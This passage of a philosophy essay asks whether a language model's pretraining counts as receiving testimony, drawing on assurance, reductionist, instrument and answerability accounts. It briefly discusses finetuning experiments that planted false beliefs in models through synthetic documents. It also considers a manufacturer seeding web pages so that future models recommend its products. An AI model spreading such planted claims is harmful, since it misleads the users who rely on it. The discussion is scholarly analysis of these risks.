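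Hinchman also requires more of Earl, the overhearer, than of Kate. Earl's belief is justified only if he can reason that Ben is trustworthy on the subject and has revealed what he believes, so what Ben believes is probably true. Hinchman agrees with Elizabeth Fricker's reductionism, at least about people who are not being addressed. Burge's acceptance principle is more permissive, since it doesn't require the hearer to be addressed. If a model is an overhearer, Hinchman's theory would require it to have evidence about its sources that it lacks for much of pretraining. But this would be the reductionists' objection again, and it would apply equally to a person who overheard a complete stranger.

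### Informants and sources of information

Lackey separates two ideas that philosophers tend to conflate. As Freiman reports, testimony can be a speaker's intentional act or a hearer's source of belief. Lackey's definition covers both. An act of communication counts as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information through its content, or if someone reasonably takes it to convey that information. The clerk's diary therefore counts as testimony about the heating failure in the second sense, even though the clerk didn't intend anyone to read it.

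Lackey's definition seems to leave room for the model to receive testimony, since the assurance view's main objection is that no speaker addresses it. But Lackey's second condition still requires someone to reasonably take the words as conveying information. The granddaughter does this when she reads the diary, but it is much less clear that a model does it during a training update. Much of the corpus counts as testimony on Lackey's definition because human writers meant to inform human readers, but this doesn't settle whether it serves as testimony for the model.

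Edward Craig distinguishes informants from sources of information by the role a person plays for someone who wants to know something. An informant treats the inquirer's question as a shared problem and helps to answer it. A source of information is anything you can learn from, such as a clock, a tree stump or a person. Miranda Fricker imagines a friend coming home from a match with a sunburned nose, which shows that the afternoon was sunny. The friend might also mutter about having forgotten the sun cream, or say so to a companion while you listen from upstairs. In all these cases you learn about the weather, but the friend is not your informant because they haven't told you anything.

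Unlike the sunburn, the remark to the companion is something the friend does, and it can be dishonest. Miranda Fricker calls a person in this role an active source of information, and she counts Ben as one for Earl. The people who wrote a corpus have much the same role for a model. They produced the information deliberately, and it can be wrong because they were careless or dishonest, but they produced it for someone else.

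Someone who is only a source of information can still be a good one. Immanuel Kant is said to have kept such regular habits that his neighbours could tell the time by him. Miranda Fricker, discussing an example of Annette Baier's, says that if he slept in one day, they would be annoyed, as they would be with a slow clock. If they had asked Kant the time and he had answered carelessly, they could reasonably have felt let down. But on an ordinary morning, a neighbour who saw Kant pass might have had just as good a reason to think it was five past nine as one who stopped him to ask.

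Young children are another problem for the claim that address is essential. According to Schmitt, adults teaching small children language usually make assertions without giving any assurance. Schmitt also objects that the assurance view can't explain how testimony gives reasons to hearers who don't yet have many reasons of other kinds. If Schmitt is right, the view has trouble with the human learners who are most like a model in that they must learn from words before they can judge speakers. Its defenders could say that these children acquire language first and testimonial justification later, but then much of their early learning would lack that justification too.

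### Whom does a published page address?

An encyclopedia's contributors don't know who will read the page on Canberra, but they intend it to inform people. Hinchman allows that a writer may be telling something to the readers of a journal. Miranda Fricker gives the example of a government committee that reports on the health risks of food additives. The committee can address the public, or even "anyone who wants to know", and a citizen who reads the report can recognise that the committee is telling the public what it found. By the same reasoning, the encyclopedia's reader would be an addressee, provided that its many contributors can jointly commit to being trustworthy.

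Not all writing is so clearly addressed to its readers. Miranda Fricker imagines a gallery visitor who listens in on a guide talking to a tour group. She says that, for this visitor, the guide is an accurate gauge of the truth, much as an anonymous booklet would be. It seems odd to treat the booklet this way but not the committee's report, since a gallery presumably prints booklets for its visitors. Perhaps a text gives readers an assurance only if they can identify someone who has taken responsibility for it. Many web pages have no named author, so their human readers may not have much of an assurance either.

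A writer who addresses "anyone who wants to know" can include readers they have never thought of, such as people born after the book came out. But a model in pretraining doesn't want to know which city is Australia's capital, and has no question that the encyclopedia's writers could be answering. It also doesn't recognise the writers' intention during an update. On Hinchman's analysis, the invitation would therefore fail even if it were open to models.

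Hinchman compares addressing an unclear audience to issuing a party invitation carelessly. A host who means to invite one block might post notices where people from other blocks will see them. The host could reasonably say that the strangers who turned up weren't invited, but would have to accept responsibility for misleading them. A writer who publishes a page on the open web may be in a similar position toward unexpected human readers. The comparison fits a model less well, because the strangers read the notice and thought it was meant for them.

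Boyd describes theories on which anyone who receives an assertion acquires rights against the speaker, even without an individual invitation, because the norms of asserting apply whoever is listening. For social media and similar places, Boyd proposes that recipients have these rights when they can reasonably expect a community to share and vet information to a certain standard. Other users would then share some responsibility with the person who posted the claim. A human who reads without posting could therefore have these rights. But the model has no expectation about what the community will do, and even if it had a right to refer challenges back to someone, it usually couldn't identify that person.

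Developers are more plausible addressees than the model, since they are members of the public and could read the page on Canberra before adding it to a corpus. A publisher might sell them an archive and guarantee that its articles meet a standard of accuracy. Developers could then complain if the articles were full of errors, as parents could complain about a bad textbook. But the publisher would be making this guarantee to the developers, and they don't pass it on by training a model on the archive. Developers don't vouch for every page they train on, since a corpus can contain one page that names Canberra as the capital and another that names Sydney.

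### Texts written for models

Some texts are written for a model. In January 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a new constitution that it uses to train them. The document describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and explains why. Anthropic says it wrote the constitution primarily for Claude, although the text mostly refers to Claude in the third person. It also says it cares about being honest with Claude, but has to balance this against other needs, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios. The writers seem to want Claude to be able to trust them.

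Much of the constitution isn't testimony, because it sets out aims and priorities instead of reporting facts. But it also makes factual claims, such as that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Anthropic gives this as a reason for Claude not to undermine human oversight. Claude could accept this claim on the writers' word, as a new employee might accept a handbook's explanation of why the company requires two signatures on a cheque.

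Claims about Claude's own character are less straightforward. Miranda Fricker quotes C. A. J. Coady's comparison of testifying with promising. A person who testifies vouches that their words already fit the facts, while a person who promises undertakes to make the facts fit their words. If developers wrote that a model was patient and then trained it on that description until it became patient, they would be doing something closer to keeping a promise. The model might end up with a true belief about itself, but the training would have made that belief true.

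Even for ordinary factual claims, writing something for a model doesn't seem to be enough to count as telling it. Suppose a father records a message for his daughter saying that her grandmother was born in Canberra, and plays it while she is asleep. He is sincere, the message is for her alone, and he would answer questions about it. Even if she woke up believing it, he would not have told her in Hinchman's sense, because she never recognised that he meant to. If he played it again at breakfast, he would be telling her. Similarly, a training update on the constitution has the same form whether its writers were addressing Claude or describing Claude to investors.

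A trained model with the constitution in its prompt could do better, because it could represent the text as a message from Anthropic to itself and respond to the reasons given. The intended audience could then at least affect how the model treats the claims, though whether this amounts to recognising an invitation and trusting the writers depends on what one thinks a model can do.

After training, a model may also be able to recognize that the constitution was written for it. A model usually can't identify the page it learned about Canberra from, but training on the constitution could teach it who wrote the document and for whom, as well as what it says. If a user asked why the model thought that models might have flawed values, it could refer the question to Anthropic. Similarly, the daughter might discover years later that her father had made the recording for her. She might then decide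 to take his word, and her belief would gain an assurance that it lacked when she first woke up.

The false documents in Slocum and colleagues' finetuning experiments were also written for models, in that they were meant to change what a model believed. But they imitated texts for human readers, and nobody was inviting the model to trust their claims. Telling, in Hinchman's sense, works through the hearer's recognition of the speaker's intention, whereas these documents could produce a belief without the model recognizing any such intention.

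### When the lack of address affects accuracy

Reliabilists have no reason to care about an invitation as such, but they should care about how it affects what people say. Miranda Fricker argues that the threat of a hearer's resentment helps keep speakers truthful. Someone who has to answer a question also has to stop and consider whether they know the answer. Encyclopedia contributors expect readers to notice mistakes and object, so they have a reason to check that Australia's capital is Canberra before they write it.

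The model benefits from writers' care not to mislead their readers, even though they weren't writing for it. Earl benefits in the same way if Ben has checked his story because he doesn't want to mislead Kate. A text that people wrote for other people therefore need not be any less accurate just because no one addressed the model. In such cases, reliabilists can ignore the missing relationship between writer and model.

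It matters that nobody is speaking to the model when an outsider could easily misunderstand the words. Suppose two regulars on a travel forum have a running joke that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and one greets the other with "Welcome back to the capital!" The other regular gets the joke, but a stranger might not, and couldn't ask without interrupting. Speakers usually adapt what they say to what their audience already knows, so people who overhear them are more likely to misunderstand. A model can learn from other text how such jokes work, but where it doesn't, it will pick up errors that the person addressed would have avoided.

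A model's inability to complain also matters more as people start to write for models. A manufacturer might publish thousands of pages that few customers will read, in the hope that future models will learn to recommend its kettles. A customer who buys a bad kettle because of an advertisement can complain, which gives the manufacturer some reason to be honest. A model can't complain about what it learned in training, and users who get a bad recommendation may never find out which pages caused it. Reliabilists should therefore expect more falsehoods in these pages than in text whose readers can complain.

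On the other hand, people also lie because they are speaking to someone. Hinchman mentions that overhearing a remark can be more convincing than being told the same thing, and Stephen's musing tone takes advantage of this. A person who thinks nobody is listening has no one to impress or deceive. The clerk in Canberra might have assured a minister in 1927 that the new building was comfortable, then written in the diary that the heating had failed. A model trained on the diary would have the more accurate account, although the clerk gave an assurance only to the minister.

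## If it is not testimony, what could support what a model learns?

Suppose the assurance view is right, and a model in pretraining receives no testimony because nobody tells it anything. What it learned about the heating in Canberra from the clerk's diary might still be supported in another way. People learn a great deal without being told, for example from tree rings, thermometers and their own memories.

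*The Nature of Testimonial Justification* (2014) distinguishes three explanations of how a listener's belief is justified. The listener might infer that a claim is true from the fact that someone made it, the processes behind the belief might be reliable, or the speaker's justification might pass to the listener along with the claim. None of these explanations involves an assurance, so each might also work for a learner nobody addressed.

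### The corpus as evidence

A historian who wants to know when a mill burned down might find a letter, an insurance claim and a sermon that all mention a fire in March 1840. Nobody wrote them for the historian, who doesn't have to take any writer's word for it, because a fire that month is the best explanation of why all three mention one. Similarly, thousands of web pages name Canberra as Australia's capital, which would be hard to explain if it weren't.

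Reductionists should welcome this kind of support, because the historian seems to use only sources such as perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the question as whether testimonial justification reduces to a combination of such sources.

This inference would support a model's belief only if the model drew it. If developers searched the corpus for sentences about Australia's capital and concluded that it is Canberra, that would justify their belief, not the model's. Pretraining doesn't require the model to draw the inference, since it can learn to predict pages without working out why people wrote them. Slocum and colleagues' experiments with disclaimers suggest that models in further training often don't draw such inferences. When thousands of documents each call their own story false, the best explanation is that someone wanted to fool language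 models, yet the models trained on them still came to treat most of the stories as true.

The facts are also not always the best explanation for a text. A historian would allow for writers leaving out what everybody knows, such as that bananas are yellow. Training apparently did not correct for this omission in models that describe bananas as green.

A trained model could draw the inference later. It might reason that it is inclined to name Canberra as Australia's capital, that its inclinations come from what people wrote, and that so many writers would be unlikely to agree on the wrong city. It can no longer consult the pages, so its evidence is the inclination itself. Similarly, a quiz contestant might think that a name wouldn't feel so familiar unless it were the answer. This is reasonable if the contestant knows how often such feelings have been right. But a model can also be inclined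 to give a birthday it never encountered, so it would need to know which of its inclinations to trust.

### The model as an instrument

Ernest Sosa thinks that understanding a speaker is rather like reading an instrument. In a passage quoted in *The Nature of Testimonial Justification*, he calls a hearer's knowledge of what a speaker thinks "a kind of instrumental knowledge". Suppose a bystander tells a tourist that the museum is round the corner. If the bystander is sincere and knows the language, the tourist can rely on the words to learn what the bystander thinks, because the bystander would not easily have said this without thinking it. To learn where the museum is, the tourist also needs the bystander to be right.

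It is doubtful whether a model's answer reveals what anyone thinks. But a user can treat the answer as direct evidence about the world, as a nurse treats a thermometer reading as evidence of a patient's temperature. It then no longer matters that the model never accepted the text it was trained on, or that the writers weren't addressing it, which are two of its differences from a human reader. A thermometer reading is evidence even though the thermometer accepts nothing and the patient isn't addressing it.

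The instrument view explains only what supports the user's belief. A thermometer's ten-year record of accuracy justifies the nurse's belief about a fever, but the thermometer has no belief to justify. If models do have belief-like states, a reliabilist can add that the same reliability supports those too. But that goes beyond the instrument view, and it brings back the question of whether a reliable learner has to filter out falsehoods.

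Users need a way to tell when to rely on the model. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes four levels of tests for cases where nobody has the right answer for comparison. Suppose a model recommends one of two routes from Sydney to Canberra. The user can repeat the question, then reword it without changing the decision. If the recommendation changes, it had little support. The user can also narrow the question, perhaps to a holiday weekend, or extend it to other times of year, to find out how far the support reaches.

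Consistency tests would expose a model that gives three different birthdays for the same person. If the model had thoroughly learned a popular error, though, it would pass them by giving the same wrong answer each time.

It is also unclear whether a model counts as an instrument. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) rejects both "testimony-based" and "instrument-based" as descriptions of the beliefs users get from chatbots, and proposes "technology-based" instead. One reason for doubt is that a thermometer responds to the patient, while a model responds to what people have written. A model may be more like a bedside screen that shows the temperature a nurse typed in. The screen may be very reliable, but only because the nurse enters the right temperature. If this comparison is right, a model still depends on other people's words even if we call it an instrument.

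Sosa's comparison also has problems with human speakers. *Knowing Full Well from Testimony?* (2019) describes two kinds of case in which a hearer's belief could easily have been false but still seems to be knowledge. If such beliefs are knowledge, learning from a speaker involves more than getting a reading that would not easily be wrong. Sosa's fuller theory treats knowledge as a belief that is correct because of the believer's competence. According to the paper, what this theory implies about such cases depends on how we describe the circumstances in which the believer tries to get things right.

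*From task structures to world models* (2023) uses the phrase "instrumental knowledge" differently, for the model's own abilities, including the ability to use language and carry out tasks. These may amount to a new kind of knowledge. The paper contrasts them with people's "worldly" knowledge and examines how far they draw on an internal model of the world. An ability to give directions to Canberra can be broad or narrow, but it makes little sense to ask whether it is justified. This account therefore avoids the difficulties about testimony by setting aside the question of what supports a belief.

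### Memory and preservation

Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia have forgotten how they learned it, but their belief doesn't seem less justified as a result. On a common view, memory preserves a belief's justification as well as its content, so a mathematician who once proved a theorem can still be justified in believing it after forgetting the proof. If so, a model's inability to identify the pages it learned from is less of a problem than it first appears.

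Memory only keeps support that a belief already had. Someone who remembers a baseless rumour for thirty years is no better justified in believing it. To defend a model's belief by appeal to memory, we have to find where its support came from before the parameters stored it. The obvious source is the people who wrote the corpus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, testimony depends on more fundamental sources such as perception, so a chain of testimony has to start with somebody who didn't learn the fact by being told. For the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital, that could be anyone who watched the parliament open there. Perhaps their justification passed to the people who wrote an encyclopedia page about Canberra, then to the page, and finally to the model.

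*The Nature of Testimonial Justification* defends the view that testimony works partly by transferring justification from speaker to hearer. One of its arguments involves two patients whose doctors tell them they have a common illness. The first doctor can distinguish it from a rare disease, and the second can't. Neither patient has heard of the rare disease, and they have the same reasons for believing the diagnosis. Even so, the first patient's belief seems better supported, apparently because that patient's doctor has a better justification to pass on.

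Suppose, in a similar case for models, that two corpora match word for word, but one was written by people who checked their claims and the other by people who guessed and happened to be right. Training on them in the same way would produce identical models. If writers can pass on their justification, what the first model learned is better supported, although no experiment on the two models could reveal a difference. Examining the two patients wouldn't reveal a difference either, so anyone who rejects the idea for this reason would have to reject it for the patients too.

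The patients believed their doctors, however, and a gradient update involves no such belief. Preservation therefore also faces the problem about acceptance, at least if passing on justification requires a listener who believes the speaker. It faces the problem about copies too. The writer whose date for the painter's death appeared on nine copied pages may have had some justification for the date, but not for giving it more weight than three independent reports. And when a model states a birthday that was never in its corpus, there is no earlier justification to preserve; the closest human comparison is a vivid memory of something that didn't happen.

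### Corrections that survive training

In an August 2026 paper, Reynolds rejects the comparison with a normal hearer and gives an account that doesn't depend on the model taking anyone's word. The model is more like a person who finds a laboratory's old notebooks and has the results of careful work without being one of the people who did it.

Whether those results offer support depends on what Reynolds calls answerability. An output is answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between the two can change what the system produces, or what its users accept or withdraw. Suppose a laboratory instrument and a language model both produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". If the instrument is calibrated, a sample with a different amount of lead would have led to a different figure. A model without access to the sample may have produced the figure only because such numbers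 are common in laboratory reports. The sentence means the same in both cases and might be true in both, but the model's version is much less answerable to the sample.

An answer has live answerability only if a new mismatch between it and the world can still change it. Suppose Australia moved its capital to Perth next month. A model with a search tool could find the news and change its answer, while one with fixed parameters and no tools would still answer Canberra. The second model's answer could still have derivative answerability, through corrections people made before training. For example, reference books that gave the parliament's location needed correcting when it left Melbourne in 1927, and later pages reflect those corrections.

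Reynolds counts only corrections made against the facts as support for what a model learns. Chemists make such corrections when they change a figure because a new measurement disagrees with it. A party newspaper may revise its articles as thoroughly as a chemistry journal does, but its editors change what bores readers or departs from the party line, so its text can help cause a model's answer without supporting it. Corrections made against the facts support an answer only if they survive both the selection of the corpus and the training.

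Several of the earlier findings seem to show how corrections can get lost. A filter may keep a paper and drop its retraction, one retraction may have little effect when many other texts describe the finding, and training may teach a model a claim even when a notice marks it as false. Reynolds's account can explain why these losses matter without treating the model as a careless hearer. The account does not require an act of acceptance or a speaker who addresses the model, but it leaves nearly all of the scrutiny to the writers.

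Developers can also correct a model in later training by rewarding it for code that passes tests or for proofs that a checking program accepts. Reynolds thinks this strengthens derivative answerability, because the standard doesn't depend on what anyone would like to hear. But it doesn't make the finished model's answers live, because the checker is no longer running when someone asks a question.

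The account makes testable predictions. Reynolds expects training to preserve general patterns more consistently than exact quotations, author lists and other details that people use to check a source. A model without access to records should therefore explain a well-documented subject competently but invent some of its references, and giving it records should specifically reduce the invented references. These results would only weakly support the account, because most references are also rare in the corpus, and models have trouble with rare facts anyway.

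A proposed medical experiment would be more informative. Guidelines or institutional records can answer some of its questions, while others require a current observation or measurement of a patient. Retrieval, which adds documents to the prompt, should mainly help with the first kind, and a measuring tool should mainly help with the second. If retrieval alone helped equally with both, Reynolds would count this against the account.

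Reynolds acknowledges that a simpler theory also predicts that each tool helps wherever it supplies relevant information. To separate the theories, researchers could have two checkers review a model's answers. The checkers would have the same information and be equally accurate alone, but one would come from the same family as the model and the other would be trained separately. Reynolds predicts that the checker that repeats fewer of the model's errors will improve the answers more. If the simpler theory considers only the information supplied, it predicts that both will improve them equally. Reynolds would also stop claiming predictive value if such a theory, fixed in advance, did as well on new combinations of tools and tasks. So far, Reynolds has tried the comparison method only on simulated data.

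These experiments mostly test live answerability, whereas what a model learns in pretraining depends on derivative answerability. This is harder to test because, as the two identical corpora show, the histories of texts can't affect what a model does if the texts are the same. Researchers could instead train one model on text from fields that correct their mistakes and another on the same amount of text from fields that don't, then ask both models questions that neither collection answers directly. If the first model were no more accurate, it would be hard to maintain that a model's answers get their support from surviving corrections.

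Reynolds presents this as an account of why systems succeed or fail, not as a theory of justification. Reliabilists could still use it to decide which process to assess. Reynolds suggests describing a process by the sources and checks behind it before finding out how well it performs. That gives another reason to separate answers about Einstein's birthday, which many people have had the chance to correct, from answers about a stranger's birthday.

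### What a library passes on

Derivative answerability resembles an older idea about meaning. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models are a technology for transmitting culture, like libraries or photocopiers, and have no beliefs or intentions. If a loose page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet because it is causally connected to what the biographer wrote.

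Models also produce new sentences, which they can't have copied. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name at random. The result, "Barack Obama was born in 1564", is new and false, but it still means something because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. They think that a language model's new sentences inherit their meaning in a more general way, through the model's sensitivity to whether its training text is intelligible. A model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish.

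A model can inherit the meanings of sentences from its corpus without inheriting support for them, since even the false sentences in a library of propaganda are meaningful. We can adapt Lederman and Mahowald's test to support by asking whether a model trained on accurate text tends to be accurate, and whether one trained on consistent errors tends to repeat them. Models seem to pass this test fairly well, but this shows only that they are sensitive to their corpus. For a model's belief about Australia to be supported, the corpus must also be sensitive to the facts about Australia. Reynolds similarly requires a model to inherit the effects of corrections as well as intelligibility.

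Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the library comparison fully accounts for what language models do. When they asked GPT-4 to describe a historical figure under an invented name, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was later executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although probably no training text used it for him. The easiest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to him. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough, so on that theory the case is evidence that models have them.

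On the library view, only a model's readers have beliefs that could be justified, as with the thermometer. If Lederman and Mahowald's doubts about it are right, the model may itself believe that Robespierre was executed, and we still have to ask what supports that belief.

### Does it matter what we call it?

Every alternative so far has relied on writers who knew what they were writing about, so we may have given up the word "testimony" too quickly. *The Nature of Testimonial Justification* counts a belief as testimonial if it is based on the content of other people's words, whether or not those words were addressed to the believer. Its examples include a tourist who asks for directions, a student who overhears a lecturer say on the telephone that a visiting speaker will arrive at midday, and an astronomer who finds a colleague's private note that it was too cloudy to see anything on 25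 January. What a model learned about Canberra seems to qualify, provided it counts as a belief at all.

An opponent can accept the definition but dispute whether "based" applies to pretraining. The astronomer understood the note, whereas a training update may only make certain words more likely to follow others. The definition can't settle this, because it is the earlier question of whether a model learns a claim or learns that the claim appears in texts. But the definition does remove the lack of an addressee as an obstacle, much as Lackey's account of testimony as a hearer's source of belief does.

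The definition also has to deal with things that nobody wrote. In an example of Alvin Plantinga's, one person knows the shape of Australia's east and west coasts and another knows the shape of its north and south coasts. If they tell each other what they know, both can learn the shape of the whole coastline, which neither knew before. Most people would call this testimony combined with inference. We could say the same of a model that correctly gives the driving time between two towns that no page mentions together, if it worked out the answer from information on different pages.

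van Woudenberg (2018), in *Reading as a source of knowledge*, would narrow the word even for people. On this view, reading is a source of knowledge in its own right, which we shouldn't equate with attending to testimony, and it can generate knowledge as well as transmit it. If that is correct, denying that a model receives testimony doesn't yet distinguish it from a person with an encyclopedia.

Whether pretraining counts as testimony affects who has to show what. If it does, an anti-reductionist can say that the model is entitled to believe by default, and its critics have to produce a defeater. If the corpus is only evidence, the model's defenders have to show that the model draws a good inference from it. If the model is only an instrument, its users need grounds for relying on it, and the question of whether the model is entitled to believe anything does not arise. On the assurance view,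 calling something testimony also implies that there is someone a believer can refer challenges to.

Even if we agreed that a model had received testimony, we would still have to ask whether it also needs beliefs about its sources' reliability, a question the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses for people. Errors would also remain errors whichever word we use. If the painter died in 1874, a model that gives 1871 because many texts copied a mistake is wrong whether we say it was told the date, read it or inferred it.
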